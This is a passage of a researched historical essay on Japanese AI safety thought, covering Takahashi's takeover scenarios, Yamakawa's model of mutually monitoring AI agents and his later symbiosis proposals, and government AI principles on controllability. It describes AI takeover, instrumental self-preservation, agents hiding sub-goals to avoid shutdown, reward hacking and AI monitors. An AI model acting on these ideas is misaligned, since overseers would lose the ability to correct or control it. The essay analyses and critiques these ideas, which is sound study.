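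For example, suppose rivals always have the capability the leader had a year earlier. If the leader's capability doubles once a year, it is only twice as capable as they are. If it doubles every three months, it is 16 times as capable, and if every month, about 4,100 times. So the time needed for experiments could determine whether one AI dominates, even though it never stops progress altogether.

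Takahashi did not estimate that time, so the central question remains open. If Yamakawa's guess of days or months from AGI to superintelligence was right, even a rival one year behind might be too late. Takahashi also thought that the tendency towards equilibrium could fail, because an AI could get a temporary lead by luck and make it permanent before the others caught up. He compared this to a "frozen accident", a chance event in evolution that later history never undoes.

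### Domination without a singleton

Takahashi mostly asked whether one AI could dominate all the others, but humanity could lose control without that happening. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes a path to disaster in which people build a self-improving AI, leading to "one or more" superintelligences with a decisive advantage over humanity. The limits Takahashi described could stop any one of several AIs from dominating the rest, yet those AIs could still overpower people. His scheme would classify this outcome as a multipolar world or an ecosystem, and neither label indicates whether humans survive.

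Later English-language writers also used branching scenarios, as in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Its decision tree splits first on whether transformative AI arrives and then on whether it takes over, meaning that AI makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. The tree resembles Takahashi's diagram, though it assigns a probability to the arrival of transformative AI. The paper also argues, as Takahashi did not, that truly explosive growth would require an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. This gives people a reason to hand over control even if no AI tries to seize it.

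Takahashi's ecosystem even more closely resembles what English-language researchers later called gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work of the economy and the state. He had already described a network of AIs that society relied on too much to switch off and whose overall behaviour nobody could predict. But he presented this mainly as the outcome if a singleton is impossible, and did not discuss whether it would itself be a disaster.

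*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes that such a loss of control would be smooth, arguing that unrest or revolution could interrupt it after years or decades. It points out that societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves and returning to a workable equilibrium, much as Takahashi assumed they would. It also warns of survivorship bias, since only people whose society has survived can draw this lesson from history.

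## Yamakawa's 2019 model of a peaceful society of AI agents

If no single AI can dominate the rest, as in Takahashi's ecosystem scenario, the world may contain many AIs that could fight each other. In *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* (2019), Yamakawa considered how they might avoid fighting. His more ambitious aim was for AIs at peace with each other to keep the peace among humans.

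Yamakawa started from the worry that technology gives more and more people the power to destroy everyone, which he pictured as a small room full of bombs. The United Nations, international law and peacekeeping missions had helped but had not ended war. Since people had never achieved full peace by themselves, he thought it worth asking whether advanced AI could do better. In his proposal, a society of AI agents would learn what people value, provide them with benefits and arbitrate their conflicts. The agents would also persuade and educate people, which would give them a lot of power.

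The plan has three conditions:

1. The AI system runs continuously and remains stable.
2. It has a way of intervening in human society that keeps the peace, based on shared values.
3. Humans can agree on at least a minimum shared value.

Yamakawa examined only the stability condition. He suggested the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as a possible source of shared values, but did not work out how the AI would intervene. Stability was a reasonable place to start, because AI agents that fight each other cannot keep the peace, and people could not settle disputes between machines that act much faster than they do. But stability is good for humans only if the other conditions also hold, because a stable AI system that intervened badly would be harder for people to remove than an unstable one.

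The paper came out in English in a journal issue on superintelligence, which Yampolskiy and Duettmann reprinted as the book *Artificial Superintelligence* (2020). In their preface, the editors hoped that AI developers would coordinate so that they could slow down when necessary and not cut corners on safety. Yamakawa wrote instead about coordination among the AIs themselves.

### Agents on an empty planet

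In Yamakawa's thought experiment, humans send a group of AI agents to an unknown planet to make it habitable. He chose this setting to simplify the structure of human conflict and to keep readers' personal histories from biasing their judgment. He also thought everyone could readily agree on the goal. One of his fictional precedents was Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible*, in which abandoned machines fight one another until a deadly swarm is left.

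The agents have to be spread out and able to act independently, because an agent facing a landslide cannot wait for instructions and a group in one place might not survive the landslide. Factories on the planet build new agents, much as a colony of social insects produces new members, but a new agent need not resemble the one that ordered it. The agents' software can move between bodies, and other agents can store, copy and restart it.

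Each agent breaks the common goal down into sub-goals that suit its body, its task and its surroundings. Yamakawa called this network of sub-goals the agent's "local values". For example, one agent might melt polar ice to thicken the atmosphere. It would melt less ice if it kept changing its sub-goals or breaking down, so it has a reason to keep its sub-goals fixed and protect its hardware.

Like Omohundro's chess machine, this agent seeks to survive because survival helps it reach its goal, though nobody programmed it to. This pattern is known as instrumental convergence. Yamakawa expected the agents to have a weaker survival instinct than animals, because their software can be restarted and an agent that nobody needs can stay switched off. He acknowledged, however, that the instinct sometimes becomes too strong.

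### Why agents with the same goal would still fight

Yamakawa thought the agents would be at peace if each could believe that "all other agents intend socially acceptable goals". A socially acceptable goal contributes to the common goal and does not conflict in practice with any other agent's local values. He saw three obstacles to this belief.

The first obstacle is communication. Links between agents sometimes fail, and Yamakawa, like Takahashi, cited the CAP theorem on the resulting delays. Another obstacle is comprehension, because agents with different bodies, knowledge and abilities can interpret the same goal differently.

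Even agents that understand each other perfectly need a lot of computation to check their sub-goals for conflicts. Suppose there are 1,000 agents with 20 sub-goals each. They form 499,500 pairs, and each pair has 400 combinations of sub-goals to compare, or about 200 million in total. The agents would have to repeat many of these checks whenever their sub-goals changed.

An easier method is for an agent to trust others that look like it. This is reasonable because the same design information probably determined both an agent's appearance and its goals. Similar agents work together with few disputes, so they form groups, and the groups become more uniform because members that fit in do better. Yamakawa summed this up with the proverb "birds of a feather flock together".

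Uniform groups cope badly with changes in their environment, and their local values differ from those of other groups. When energy or materials run short, agents favour their own group and ignore or block the others. They use more of their resources for attack and defence, which leaves less for making the planet habitable, and in the worst case they destroy the whole society.

In Yamakawa's model, all the agents have the same final goal and never lie, yet they still end up in an arms race. Giving every AI a good goal would therefore not be enough to prevent conflict among them.

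### The distributed goal management system

Yamakawa's solution was a distributed goal management system, which coordinates the agents' sub-goals without a central controller. It has three functions.

In Yamakawa's model, agents normally settle conflicts by arbitration. If one group wants to melt a glacier for the atmosphere and another wants to save it for drinking water, a third agent estimates how much each sub-goal contributes to the common goal and how well it fits that goal. Both sides must obey the ruling. If an agent's local values have drifted away from the common goal and it cannot correct them, another agent works out new sub-goals and assigns them to it.

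Arbitration takes time, so the system also has an emergency function. If melting the glacier is about to flood a factory, other agents can suspend the work or temporarily shut down the agent responsible. To detect such dangers, agents monitor each other's local values and check their own. Yamakawa compared this to established safety engineering, such as that used for aircraft.

The remaining function is to assign tasks according to what each agent can understand. For example, an agent that understands drilling but not climate can drill but should not arbitrate a dispute about the atmosphere.

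Yamakawa based the system on multi-agent planning, a field that had developed since the early 1990s, and acknowledged that a practical version would require more research. The obstacles to sharing goals also affect the arbitrators, which have to hear from both sides, understand them and calculate the consequences of a ruling. Assigning tasks by understanding helps arbitrators understand the two sides, and emergency suspension gives them more time to hear from both and calculate the consequences. But if a link fails, an agent with outdated information might shut down another that is working correctly. Two rival groups might also each judge the other to be an emergency.

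Yamakawa thought humans were in a much worse position than AI agents to keep the peace. Death is irreversible, so people cling to life and compete for resources. They reproduce only within their own species, which gives them a reason to protect their own kind. They also judge each other's intentions partly by appearance. A state can never be certain what another state intends, so almost every state has an army.

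These differences are real, but they explain less than Yamakawa suggested. Like humans, his agents compete for resources, judge by appearance and form rival groups until the goal management system stops them. Courts and police forces are rough human equivalents of that system. Much of the agents' advantage comes from his assumption that they are honest, and humans who never lied would probably also have fewer wars.

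### Good faith and a correct goal

Yamakawa explicitly assumed that the agents are programmed to act in good faith, so they never pretend, lie or betray. He also assumed that they receive the common goal correctly. These assumptions set aside alignment, the problem that English-language safety researchers considered hardest.

The mission's goal of making a planet habitable is easy to agree on, but "habitable" is hard to define. Suppose engineers define it as air with 21% oxygen and a temperature between 10 and 30 degrees. Air that also contained 10% carbon dioxide would meet this definition but kill the settlers. The goal management system would not catch the mistake, because every arbitrator would use the same definition. If one agent tried to remove the carbon dioxide at the expense of the official targets, the others might shut it down for pursuing an unacceptable sub-goal.

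The assumption of good faith also fits badly with Yamakawa's account of self-preservation. He expected agents to develop a reason to keep running, but he let other agents switch them off if their sub-goals looked suspicious. This would give an agent a reason to hide its sub-goals. Even if the shutdown were temporary and the software could be restarted, the agent could not pursue its goal while switched off, and it might expect to restart with different sub-goals.

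A thought experiment can leave out one problem in order to study another, and conflict among well-intentioned AIs deserves study. But Yamakawa's conclusion that a stable AI system "will be achievable" was too strong. He had shown at most that one might be achievable if somebody first solved alignment.

### Who governs the peacekeeper?

Yamakawa suggested that the system could begin as conventional AI with human operators and later become almost autonomous and worldwide. He noted that the operators might distort its rulings for their own benefit, which he called a new issue but did not resolve. Greater autonomy would reduce the operators' influence, but it would also make the system harder for anyone else to correct.

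Yamakawa compared his proposal to the philosopher Émile Torres's "friendly supersingleton", a global authority to which humanity would give up its right to govern in exchange for security. He thought his own version was more feasible because it depended less on future technology. It was also distributed, so it could survive the loss of some of its parts. But this does little to protect people from the system, because if thousands of agents all enforce the same goal, a country that loses a ruling has nobody else to appeal to.

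Yamakawa pointed out that voting among AI agents is pointless because software can be copied indefinitely, so a program could win any vote by copying itself. Instead, he wanted the agents to propose many different plans and choose the one they predicted would contribute most to the common goal. He thought equal votes were still appropriate for humans, but did not say how they could vote to overrule or replace the peacekeeper.

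That leaves most of the power with whoever writes the common goal. The Sustainable Development Goals would be hard to enforce because they include both economic growth and action on climate change. If one country wanted a coal plant and its neighbour objected, each could cite a goal in its favour. The arbitrator would have to decide how much weight to give each goal, which is what the countries disagree about.

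### From an ecosystem to symbiosis

In the 2019 model, Yamakawa developed an idea that he had written down in July 2015 and later shared with the Future of Life Institute. He imagined an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents" made up of augmented humans and public AIs. A superintelligence would oversee it and balance the happiness of all humans against the survival of humankind. The ecosystem would be too complex for any human to understand completely, but humans could still control its "basic directions", and everyone would receive a proper share of its wealth.

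By 2023, Yamakawa no longer expected human control to last. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo reused the goal management system but replaced the goal set by humans with "survival of information", which they took to be the universal goal of life. They argued that advanced AI would probably come to ignore goals that people gave it. For example, an AI that gets its reward by reading a number on a display through a camera can cover the display with a piece of paper that has a better number on it.

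This argument undermines the 2019 model, whose agents keep the goal they were given. Yamakawa and Matsuo responded by proposing that humanity gradually hand over its dominant position to a society of digital life forms and raise them "with parental love", rather than by looking for a more durable goal that served humans. Humans would eventually relate to these successors as animals and plants now relate to humans. Matsuo was now considering how humans might keep a place in a society run by AI, whereas his ethics committee had asked AI six years earlier to meet human standards before it joined society.

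The goal Yamakawa and Matsuo chose offers humans little protection, since a good archive could preserve information about people after the last person had died. They conceded that their case for the goal was incomplete and that they had adopted it because they had no promising alternative. They also admitted that readers might be uncomfortable with a future in which human-like patterns in software were the only trace of humanity.

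They withdrew the manuscript from a journal. In *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, Yamakawa (2024) reworked the manuscript's first half to emphasise human survival and left out the proposal that humans retire. He still thought that humans could not manage a society of digital life forms. The society would therefore have to sustain itself before it could support humans, which made the stability he had studied in 2019 even more important.

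The same year, he proposed a new field called post-singularity symbiosis. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* starts from the premise that humans cannot control superintelligence as they wish. Yamakawa acknowledged that superintelligence might be more than a century away, that humanity might stop its development, or that somebody might find a way to control it, but he wanted a plan in case none of these happened.

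The field has three parts. Researchers would study how a superintelligence might behave, including how its goals could become unstable and when it would no longer need humans. They would also look for ways to influence it, perhaps with a brain-like AI as a mediator. Yamakawa still hoped that likeness to the brain would help AI and people understand each other. Finally, they would help humans adapt, such as by finding new purposes in a world without traditional work and by building decentralised societies that no single AI could easily dominate.

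Some of the proposals conflict. Yamakawa suggested that humans might prepare weapons against a superintelligence, or bluff that they had kill switches, but he warned that this could destroy its trust in humans. A superintelligence would probably also see through the bluff.

In June 2025 Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which called for humans and AIs to flourish together and protect each other's well-being. One reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving alignment or control, because otherwise the AI would eventually do something catastrophic. Another replied that the manifesto did not rule out such work, and that humans should also prepare for an AI that is only partly aligned. That possibility is a good reason to study symbiosis as a fallback. But the objection is right about full coexistence, since an AI that reliably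 protects human well-being is already aligned in the way that matters most.

According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa said in July 2025 that friendly AIs might manage technologies that could cause catastrophe. He proposed an "AI immune system" in which AIs would monitor and control rogue AIs, much as agents in the 2019 model watched each other. This new version of the peacekeeping plan at least allows for agents that act in bad faith.

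In 2019 Yamakawa assumed that programmers could make the agents honest, but he later began to ask where good faith might come from. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) put forward the "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis", that advanced AI may come to hold benevolent values under certain conditions. *Emergent Machine Ethics* (Yamakawa and Endo, 2025) proposed studying how humans and AIs could form ethical norms that favour symbiosis.

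## The communications ministry's principles for AI developers

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) considered using AI to supervise AI while drafting principles for AI developers, which it hoped other countries would share. This was three years before Yamakawa published his model of AI agents that watch each other. The ministry's advisers disagreed about whether humans could control future AI at all.

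### From a study group to the G7

In February 2015, the research institute of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications set up a study group on the future of information technology under Jun Murai of Keio University. According to the ministry's *Report 2015* (2015), the group's main view was that by about 2045 AI might surpass people in some respects but would not match human intelligence as a whole, including physical and social abilities. Members also discussed whether superintelligence might appear later. They imagined AI systems in different fields adjusting to each other in ways people could not understand, and called on governments, companies and universities worldwide to start studying the risks immediately.

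From February 2016, Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo led a new group that the ministry asked to look ahead to the 2040s. In the group's interim report that April, the ministry responded to the fear that AI would outdo people, take their jobs and rule them by saying that humans still design AI systems and make the rules of the games those systems play. This is not very reassuring, because people can fail to control a system they designed, as with Omohundro's chess machine.

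Later that month, Japan hosted the first meeting of G7 information ministers in 21 years, in Takamatsu. Before the meeting, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* reported that the government wanted international rules that developers would have to follow. The communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, brought a milder proposal, a one-page list of eight principles and a request for discussion. *Towards AI Network Society*, a ministry official's slides (Tsuchiya, 2018), described the aim as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework" and recorded that the other countries agreed to the proposal. The Japan Times' *Japan pushes basic AI rules G-7 tech meeting* (2016) reported only general support for further discussion.

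At the closing press conference, Takaichi mentioned the prediction that AI would some day match human intelligence. She wanted the G7 to develop principles together with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), the British, EU, Italian, American and German representatives then talked about internet access, data flows and standards, but did not mention AI.

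In October 2016 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications created the Conference toward AI Network Society, an advisory group of experts from universities and industry, to turn the list into guidelines. The group's draft, which had nine principles, came out on 28 July 2017 with the ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society*.

### What the ministry meant by an "AI network"

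The ministry defined an AI network system as a communications network that has AI among its components. It expected such networks to develop in four stages. At first, AIs would work separately to help people. They would then link up and coordinate whole areas of society, and later they would extend people's physical and mental abilities. In the last stage, humans and AI networks would coexist in a "Wisdom Network Society". The ministry defined wisdom as a human ability to deal with things by using data, knowledge and intelligence, so wisdom would still come from people even if machines supplied the intelligence.

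In a December 2016 discussion paper, the Conference's secretariat, which the ministry's institute provided, proposed that the guidelines not define AI. They would cover any AI system that could connect to a network, which meant nearly all AI systems.

Two of the experts whom Wright interviewed for *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* disagreed about where the concept came from. One thought it reflected a Japanese way of thinking that does not separate subject from object, as Western thought does, and sees humans and AI as dependent on each other. The other attributed it to a "political struggle between three ministries". In this expert's view, AI belonged to the economy ministry if it was an industry and to the education and science ministry if it was a technology, but MIC could claim it by stressing networks.

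The ministry's earlier vocabulary supports the second account. The 2015 group wrote about "Intelligent ICT" (information and communications technology), and Sudoh's group had "ICT" in its name before it switched to "AI networking". Both terms place AI within communications. The first account fits poorly with the ministry's stated goal of a human-centred society in which people use AI networks on their own initiative, because that goal separates the user from the thing used. But at least one member, Koichi Hori, did think that intelligence lies in people, tools and surroundings together. The ministry probably chose the term to claim AI as part of its remit, and some of its advisers then read into it a philosophy they liked.

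The concept was useful for thinking about safety because AI systems that are harmless on their own can cause harm when they interact. Suppose two online shops sell the same rare book for about 1,000 yen. One shop's program always charges 20% more than its rival, and the other's always charges 1% less. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 1.2 × 0.99, or 1.188, so after 30 rounds the book costs about 176,000 yen. Both programs work as their developers intended, and testing either one alone would reveal no fault.

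### How the list changed between 2016 and 2017

The table compares the Takamatsu handout, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, with the 2017 wording in the OECD policy database's entry *AI R&D Guidelines*.

| Principle | April 2016 | July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Not on the list | Pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work together |
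| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain judgments |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to controllability |
| Safety | Take care not to endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties | Take care not to harm their lives, bodies or property through actuators or other devices |
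| Security | Ensure robustness and dependability | Pay attention to security |
| Privacy | Take care not to infringe the privacy of users and third parties | Much the same |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Much the same |
| User assistance | Support users and give them suitable choices | Much the same |
| Accountability | Be accountable to users and other stakeholders | Make efforts to be accountable to them |

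The 2017 wording is weaker than the 2016 wording in several places. Developers had to "ensure" transparency, controllability and security in 2016, but only "pay attention" to them in 2017. JSAI's board had softened the society's code in much the same way a few months earlier.

The new principle, collaboration, went to the top of the list. The secretariat had considered this order in December 2016, noting that people tend to cite the first two or three items of a list as examples. If transparency and controllability came first, the guidelines would seem to be mostly about risk, whereas starting with collaboration would also draw attention to the benefits of AI. The drawback was that the list would open with a principle that applies to any computer network. User assistance fell from second place to eighth.

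### What controllability would involve

The secretariat's paper gives the most detailed picture of what the advisers had in mind, although it put its proposals as questions and they were not the final text. It suggested three main measures:

- **Testing in isolation:** If an AI seemed likely to escape control, or if nobody could tell, developers would test it in a closed laboratory with no connection to outside networks before releasing it.
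- **Checking the design:** Developers would check both that the system met its formal specification and that it did what people actually wanted.
- **Continued supervision:** Humans, or other AI systems that people could trust, would be able to stop, disconnect or repair the AI after its release.

The secretariat cited Bostrom for the isolated tests and the Future of Life Institute's research priorities for the design checks. It also cited Amodei and colleagues on reward hacking, in which an AI meets its stated goal but defeats the goal's purpose. Takahashi had raised a more extreme version, in which an AI tampers with its own reward function, with the subcommittee on development principles. The ministry's advisers therefore knew the main worries of English-language safety researchers and had some of their proposed remedies to consider.

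They also saw problems with the remedies. One member pointed out that an emergency stop could itself cause an accident, so developers would have to plan how to hand control back to a human. For example, a car that switches itself off on a motorway could cause a crash. Satoshi Kurihara warned that many simple agents can behave very differently as a group than they do individually, and suggested testing such systems in an enclosed "AI ranch". How to supervise an AI that improves itself or builds other AIs remained an open question.

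The words "by humans" may have been dropped from the controllability principle so that trustworthy AI could do some of the supervising, though the secretariat gave no reason for the omission. A network that only other machines could control would not have satisfied the 2016 wording but might satisfy the 2017 wording.

The secretariat also proposed exempting research in sealed laboratories from the guidelines, out of respect for academic freedom. Developers would only have to prepare to meet the principles by the time they connected the AI to the outside world. The exemption is reasonable for most research, but it relies on the laboratory being able to contain whatever it builds.

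### The dispute about whether humans could control AI

One of Wright's interviewees, who helped draft the principles, recalled that the drafters struggled to agree about control. Some computer scientists in the group argued that humans would not be able to control AI in the future, while legal scholars insisted that they must. The drafters therefore "tried to take an abstract and soft law approach" that experts from different fields could accept, and avoided anything resembling a legal code.

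The interviewee was speaking about four years later, but comments in the secretariat's paper fit the account. Kuze, a member of the subcommittee, thought it would be difficult to guarantee transparency or controllability, but that developers had to do something. Susumu Hirano, who wrote on robot law, worried about accidents that no designer could have foreseen and nobody would be responsible for. Another legal scholar, Ohya, thought the purpose of the principles should be to avoid this gap in liability.

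The computer scientists were making a prediction and the lawyers were stating a requirement, so the two sides did not strictly contradict each other. If both were right, developers should not release such an AI, and perhaps should not build it. The compromise avoided this conclusion, because a developer could pay attention to controllability, decide that nobody could control the system, and release it anyway without clearly violating that principle.

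### Hori's distributed intelligence and guardian AI

Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo and a member of JSAI's ethics committee, gave the Conference slides and a draft essay at its first meeting. He doubted the guidelines would achieve much when huge American companies were already far ahead. He also thought citizens, rather than governments, should decide on AI ethics. He wrote that he could have told the committee it was meaningless but was "not so brave".

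Hori did not expect a single superintelligence. He expected countless small intelligent devices throughout society, which would amplify what people could do and blur the boundary between human and machine intelligence. It would therefore make little sense to program ethics into one central mind. He wanted each component to meet some basic engineering standards:

1. **Transparency:** People should know how a component works, or at least the principles behind it.
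2. **Accountability:** An AI should be able to explain its judgments where the use requires it.
3. **Traceability:** People should be able to find out what caused an accident, perhaps with the help of special components that record what the others do.
4. **Controllability:** People should be able to control the machine if they need to. Hori considered this the most important.

How much explanation people need depends on the task. Hori thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was transparent enough for a game because researchers understood its general method. But he also imagined an internet-connected toilet that analyses its user's health and tells them they will die within a month. If the toilet has only learned patterns from other people's data, it can't explain why or suggest what to do.

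A network can be uncontrollable even when each of its components is controllable, as happened with the two bookshops. Hori recognised this and doubted that people could directly control every AI around them. He proposed a "guardian AI" that would watch other systems and step in to prevent bad results. Each person could have a guardian suited to their own wishes, which would work much like a more intelligent virus scanner.

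Like virus scanners, which often miss new viruses, a guardian might miss a danger that nobody had anticipated. A guardian capable enough to restrain a very powerful AI would itself need somebody to control it. And if one person's guardian tries to make a self-driving car brake while another's tries to make it swerve, something has to decide between them. Yamakawa gave his agents arbitrators and a common goal to deal with the same problem, but Hori's guardians would have neither.

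Hori raised a blunter objection on one of his own slides, that losing control is what the singularity means. He answered that people should still do everything they can to avoid it. His essay lists 17 common anxieties about AI, from most abstract to most concrete, starting with human extinction. He had heard that quite a few people would accept extinction as natural evolution, but he disagreed because AI is a human invention. He thought it was natural for humanity to try to survive.

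### Transparency and safety

The 2016 principle required that people be able to explain and verify an AI's behaviour, which was difficult with deep learning. The secretariat therefore proposed a looser requirement for an AI's judgments. If an AI could endanger people or make important decisions about them, developers would have to make its inputs, outputs and communications verifiable, but would only have to try to make its judgments verifiable and explainable, as far as technology and cost allowed.

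If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, its records might show that the camera had a clear view and that the car did not brake. Investigators could then rule out a broken camera but might still not know why the software failed to react. The principle is useful for settling who is liable, but less so for finding out whether an AI has a dangerous goal, because that depends on the AI's internal reasoning.

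The safety principle mainly concerns physical harm caused by actuators, the moving parts of a machine, such as a robot's arm or a car's brakes. The secretariat suggested limiting a robot's strength or speed, adding monitoring devices, and building in such protections from the design stage. If developers programmed a car to choose whom to protect in an unavoidable crash, they would also have to explain that choice to its users.

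An AI can also do serious harm without moving anything. JSAI's ethics committee had worried about chatbots that talk people into crimes, which the wording about actuators and other devices does not obviously cover. The principles on ethics and user assistance might apply, but they are vaguer. The ethics principle extended to unfair discrimination, and Wright notes that it referred to international human rights and humanitarian law.

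### Soft law and the objections from industry

The secretariat argued that AI was at an early stage and that binding law would be premature, at least until harm became clearly likely. Waiting is sensible for faulty products, because lawmakers can learn from the first cases, but it is riskier for a highly capable AI that escapes control, because they might not be able to act after the first clear case.

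However, the secretariat looked for ways to give the principles practical effect. Governments could attach conditions to the AI they bought and the research they funded. An independent body could certify systems that met the principles, and buyers of certified systems could receive legal protection. If a certified self-driving taxi hit a pedestrian, for example, the law might treat the taxi company as blameless and make the developer pay. This followed Hori's hope that the market would reward developers who kept to the guidelines, though he doubted that a market with a few giant firms was working properly.

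The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business lobby for internet companies, objected on 31 January 2017, the last day of the ministry's public consultation. It argued that innovation needs a free and open environment, and that certification and pressure to disclose information could discourage developers. It also asked the ministry to explain how AI differs from ordinary computer systems, which was fair because the guidelines did not define AI. JANE's suggestion that privacy problems are better left to the end-user stage is weaker, because even careful users cannot remove personal data that a developer has already used to train a system.

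The 2017 draft was acceptable to industry in most respects. It described itself as non-binding, and its basic philosophies included avoiding excessive burdens on developers. The nine principles themselves contained no certification scheme. JANE may have influenced this, but the secretariat had proposed a non-binding framework before the consultation.

The draft also did not rank its principles, although they could conflict. Detailed records, for instance, make an AI more transparent but may invade its users' privacy. The secretariat thought a general commitment to balancing benefits and risks might make a ranking unnecessary. Without a ranking, developers had to strike the balance themselves.

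### From developers to users

An AI that keeps learning can change after its developer sells it. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) therefore gave responsibilities to the people and companies that use AI. For example, a self-driving taxi company and its passengers both count as users, but the company has more duties.

The ten utilisation principles are proper use, data quality, collaboration, safety, security, privacy, human dignity and autonomy, fairness, transparency, and accountability. Controllability is no longer a separate principle. The Conference mentioned loss of control as one of the risks of connecting AI systems, and discussed human intervention under the principle of proper use.

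It suggested several criteria for when a human should make the final decision: whose rights are at stake, how reliable the AI is compared with a person, how much time there is, and how capable the user is. A doctor usually has time to question an AI's reading of a scan, while the passenger in a self-driving car may have less than a second. The reliability criterion would give people less reason to intervene as AI improved, so human control could shrink as the systems became more powerful.

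Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional lawyer, thought the ministry's aim of "human-centric" AI was admirable but needed more content. In Keio University's *How to Create a Free and Fair Society Amidst AI Networking*, a discussion from February 2019, he gave the example of credit scoring. An AI can judge people more accurately if it records everything they do, but this reduces their privacy. Favoring either accuracy or privacy could count as human-centric, so the term alone is not enough to choose between them.

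The Conference published the final version as the AI Utilization Guidelines in 2019. It kept the ten principles but, as Wright points out, did not specifically mention human rights. The experts Wright interviewed believed the ministry's work had influenced the principles the OECD and the G20 adopted that year.

The Conference continued after the debates of 2016, and its AI governance group held its 29th meeting in February 2026, with Hirano as chair and Sudoh attending, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 29 回）議事概要* (2026). The group also shares a working group on AI risks with the economy ministry, one of MIC's old rivals for control of AI policy.

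## The Cabinet Office and the 2019 Social Principles

In May 2016, a month after the communications ministry took its eight principles to the G7, the Cabinet Office set up an Advisory Board on AI and Human Society. The board worked under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chaired (Harayama, 2016, *Artificial Intelligence and Society*). Yuko Harayama, a council member, chaired the board. Its twelve members included Matsuo and Ema from JSAI's ethics committee, along with lawyers, economists and engineers.

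The board's report came out on 24 March 2017. According to the minutes of the board's last meeting, that January, officials wanted anyone to be able to read the main text in an hour or two, so they moved the details into an appendix of over 120 pages. They also used the term "AI technologies" rather than "AI". Noriko Arai, a mathematician on the board, explained that the word "AI" makes people think artificial intelligence already exists, when researchers had so far only produced useful techniques while trying to build it.

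### Working from cases

The board chose four fields that were close to daily life or in which Japanese industry was strong: mobility, manufacturing, personal services such as medicine and finance, and conversation. Members imagined products that might soon exist in each field and listed the problems these could cause. They sorted the problems into six classes, three from ELSI (ethical, legal and social) and three of their own (economic, educational, and research and development).

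Japan's Cabinet Office published the results as a large table. Self-driving cars appear in all six classes, and the last column here gives a problem of the same class from another field.

| Class | Self-driving car | Another case |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Who decides whom the car protects in an unavoidable crash? | Must a chatbot always identify itself as AI? |
| Legal | Who is responsible for an accident? | Who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis? |
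| Economic | Can insurers still set premiums by the driver's record if the software drives? | Should a basic income share out the wealth from automated factories? |
| Educational | How will drivers learn when to rely on the AI? | Will people who get personal recommendations lose the ability to find things for themselves? |
| Social | Should elderly people have to use self-driving cars? | Will people become addicted to chatbots? |
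| Research and development | How can engineers cut a hacked car off from the network and stop its automatic control? | How can engineers record how much of an artwork AI made? |

The board then compared the entries in each row to find common issues. In the legal row, cars, robotic suits, diagnosis and machine translation all raised the question of who is responsible when something goes wrong. The board recommended deciding responsibility according to how advanced the technology is, and using insurance for unpredictable risks.

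Arai was not satisfied with insurance as a solution. Cars from two manufacturers could learn from different data and behave differently in the same emergency, possibly without anyone knowing why. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city and self-driving cars would kill ten, two of them in crashes that no human driver would have caused. Insurance can compensate all ten families, but it doesn't settle who should pay the premiums or whether such a car should be on the road. The board left open whether laws based on individual responsibility would be adequate for these accidents.

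The national science museum in Tokyo presented similar cases to its visitors. By January 2017 it had held 33 workshops and collected 270 comments from 150 people. Hopes and worries were about equally common. One visitor thought it would be sad to go home to visit family and be met by a self-driving car instead of a parent.

The case method is good at finding problems like these, which experts on liability or labour law might miss. It is much less useful for dangers that come from no particular product, and the table does not include the one raised by Kazuo Hashimoto, an engineer on the board. He worried about systems that act on their own decisions, share what they learn with other systems and draw on the internet. He thought they might learn faster than their designers had imagined, and that people might then be unable to trace their actions. Arai replied that companies could not take responsibility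 for everything their products might later connect to, so this needed separate research.

### The column on machines surpassing people

The board put AGI and superintelligence in a boxed column called "Will AI surpass humans?", to keep them separate from the main report. According to the official who presented the draft, experts thought superintelligence very unlikely to emerge from existing techniques such as machine learning, and saw no prospect of it for several decades. At the end of the column, the board accepted both realistic discussion of current technology and planning for the worst case, however improbable, as legitimate, but left the relationship between the two for later.

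The forecast was too confident, because by 2026 machine learning had advanced so far that "several decades" was no longer a safe assumption. The last part of the column holds up better because it gave the government a reason to study catastrophe even if the forecast was right, but the board had no plan for such a study.

The omission was deliberate. Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist, pointed out that a scenario such as human extinction would obviously raise legal questions too, and asked the board to say at the start of the report that it had chosen a narrower focus. Harayama agreed to make this clearer.

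Matsuo, who had just returned from Asilomar, also gave the board a first-hand account of English-language safety research. Many researchers there had wanted to teach machines human values. He said psychologists had objected that a machine could not learn values by watching people, because people's behaviour doesn't match the values they profess. A military specialist had called value alignment naive in such a disorderly world. Matsuo thought the discussion had been very close to the board's own. Both had raised doubts about whose values to use, but they were less alike on superintelligence, to which Asilomar had given several principles and the board one column. Harayama hoped to put news of this kind on the board's website.

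### Society 5.0

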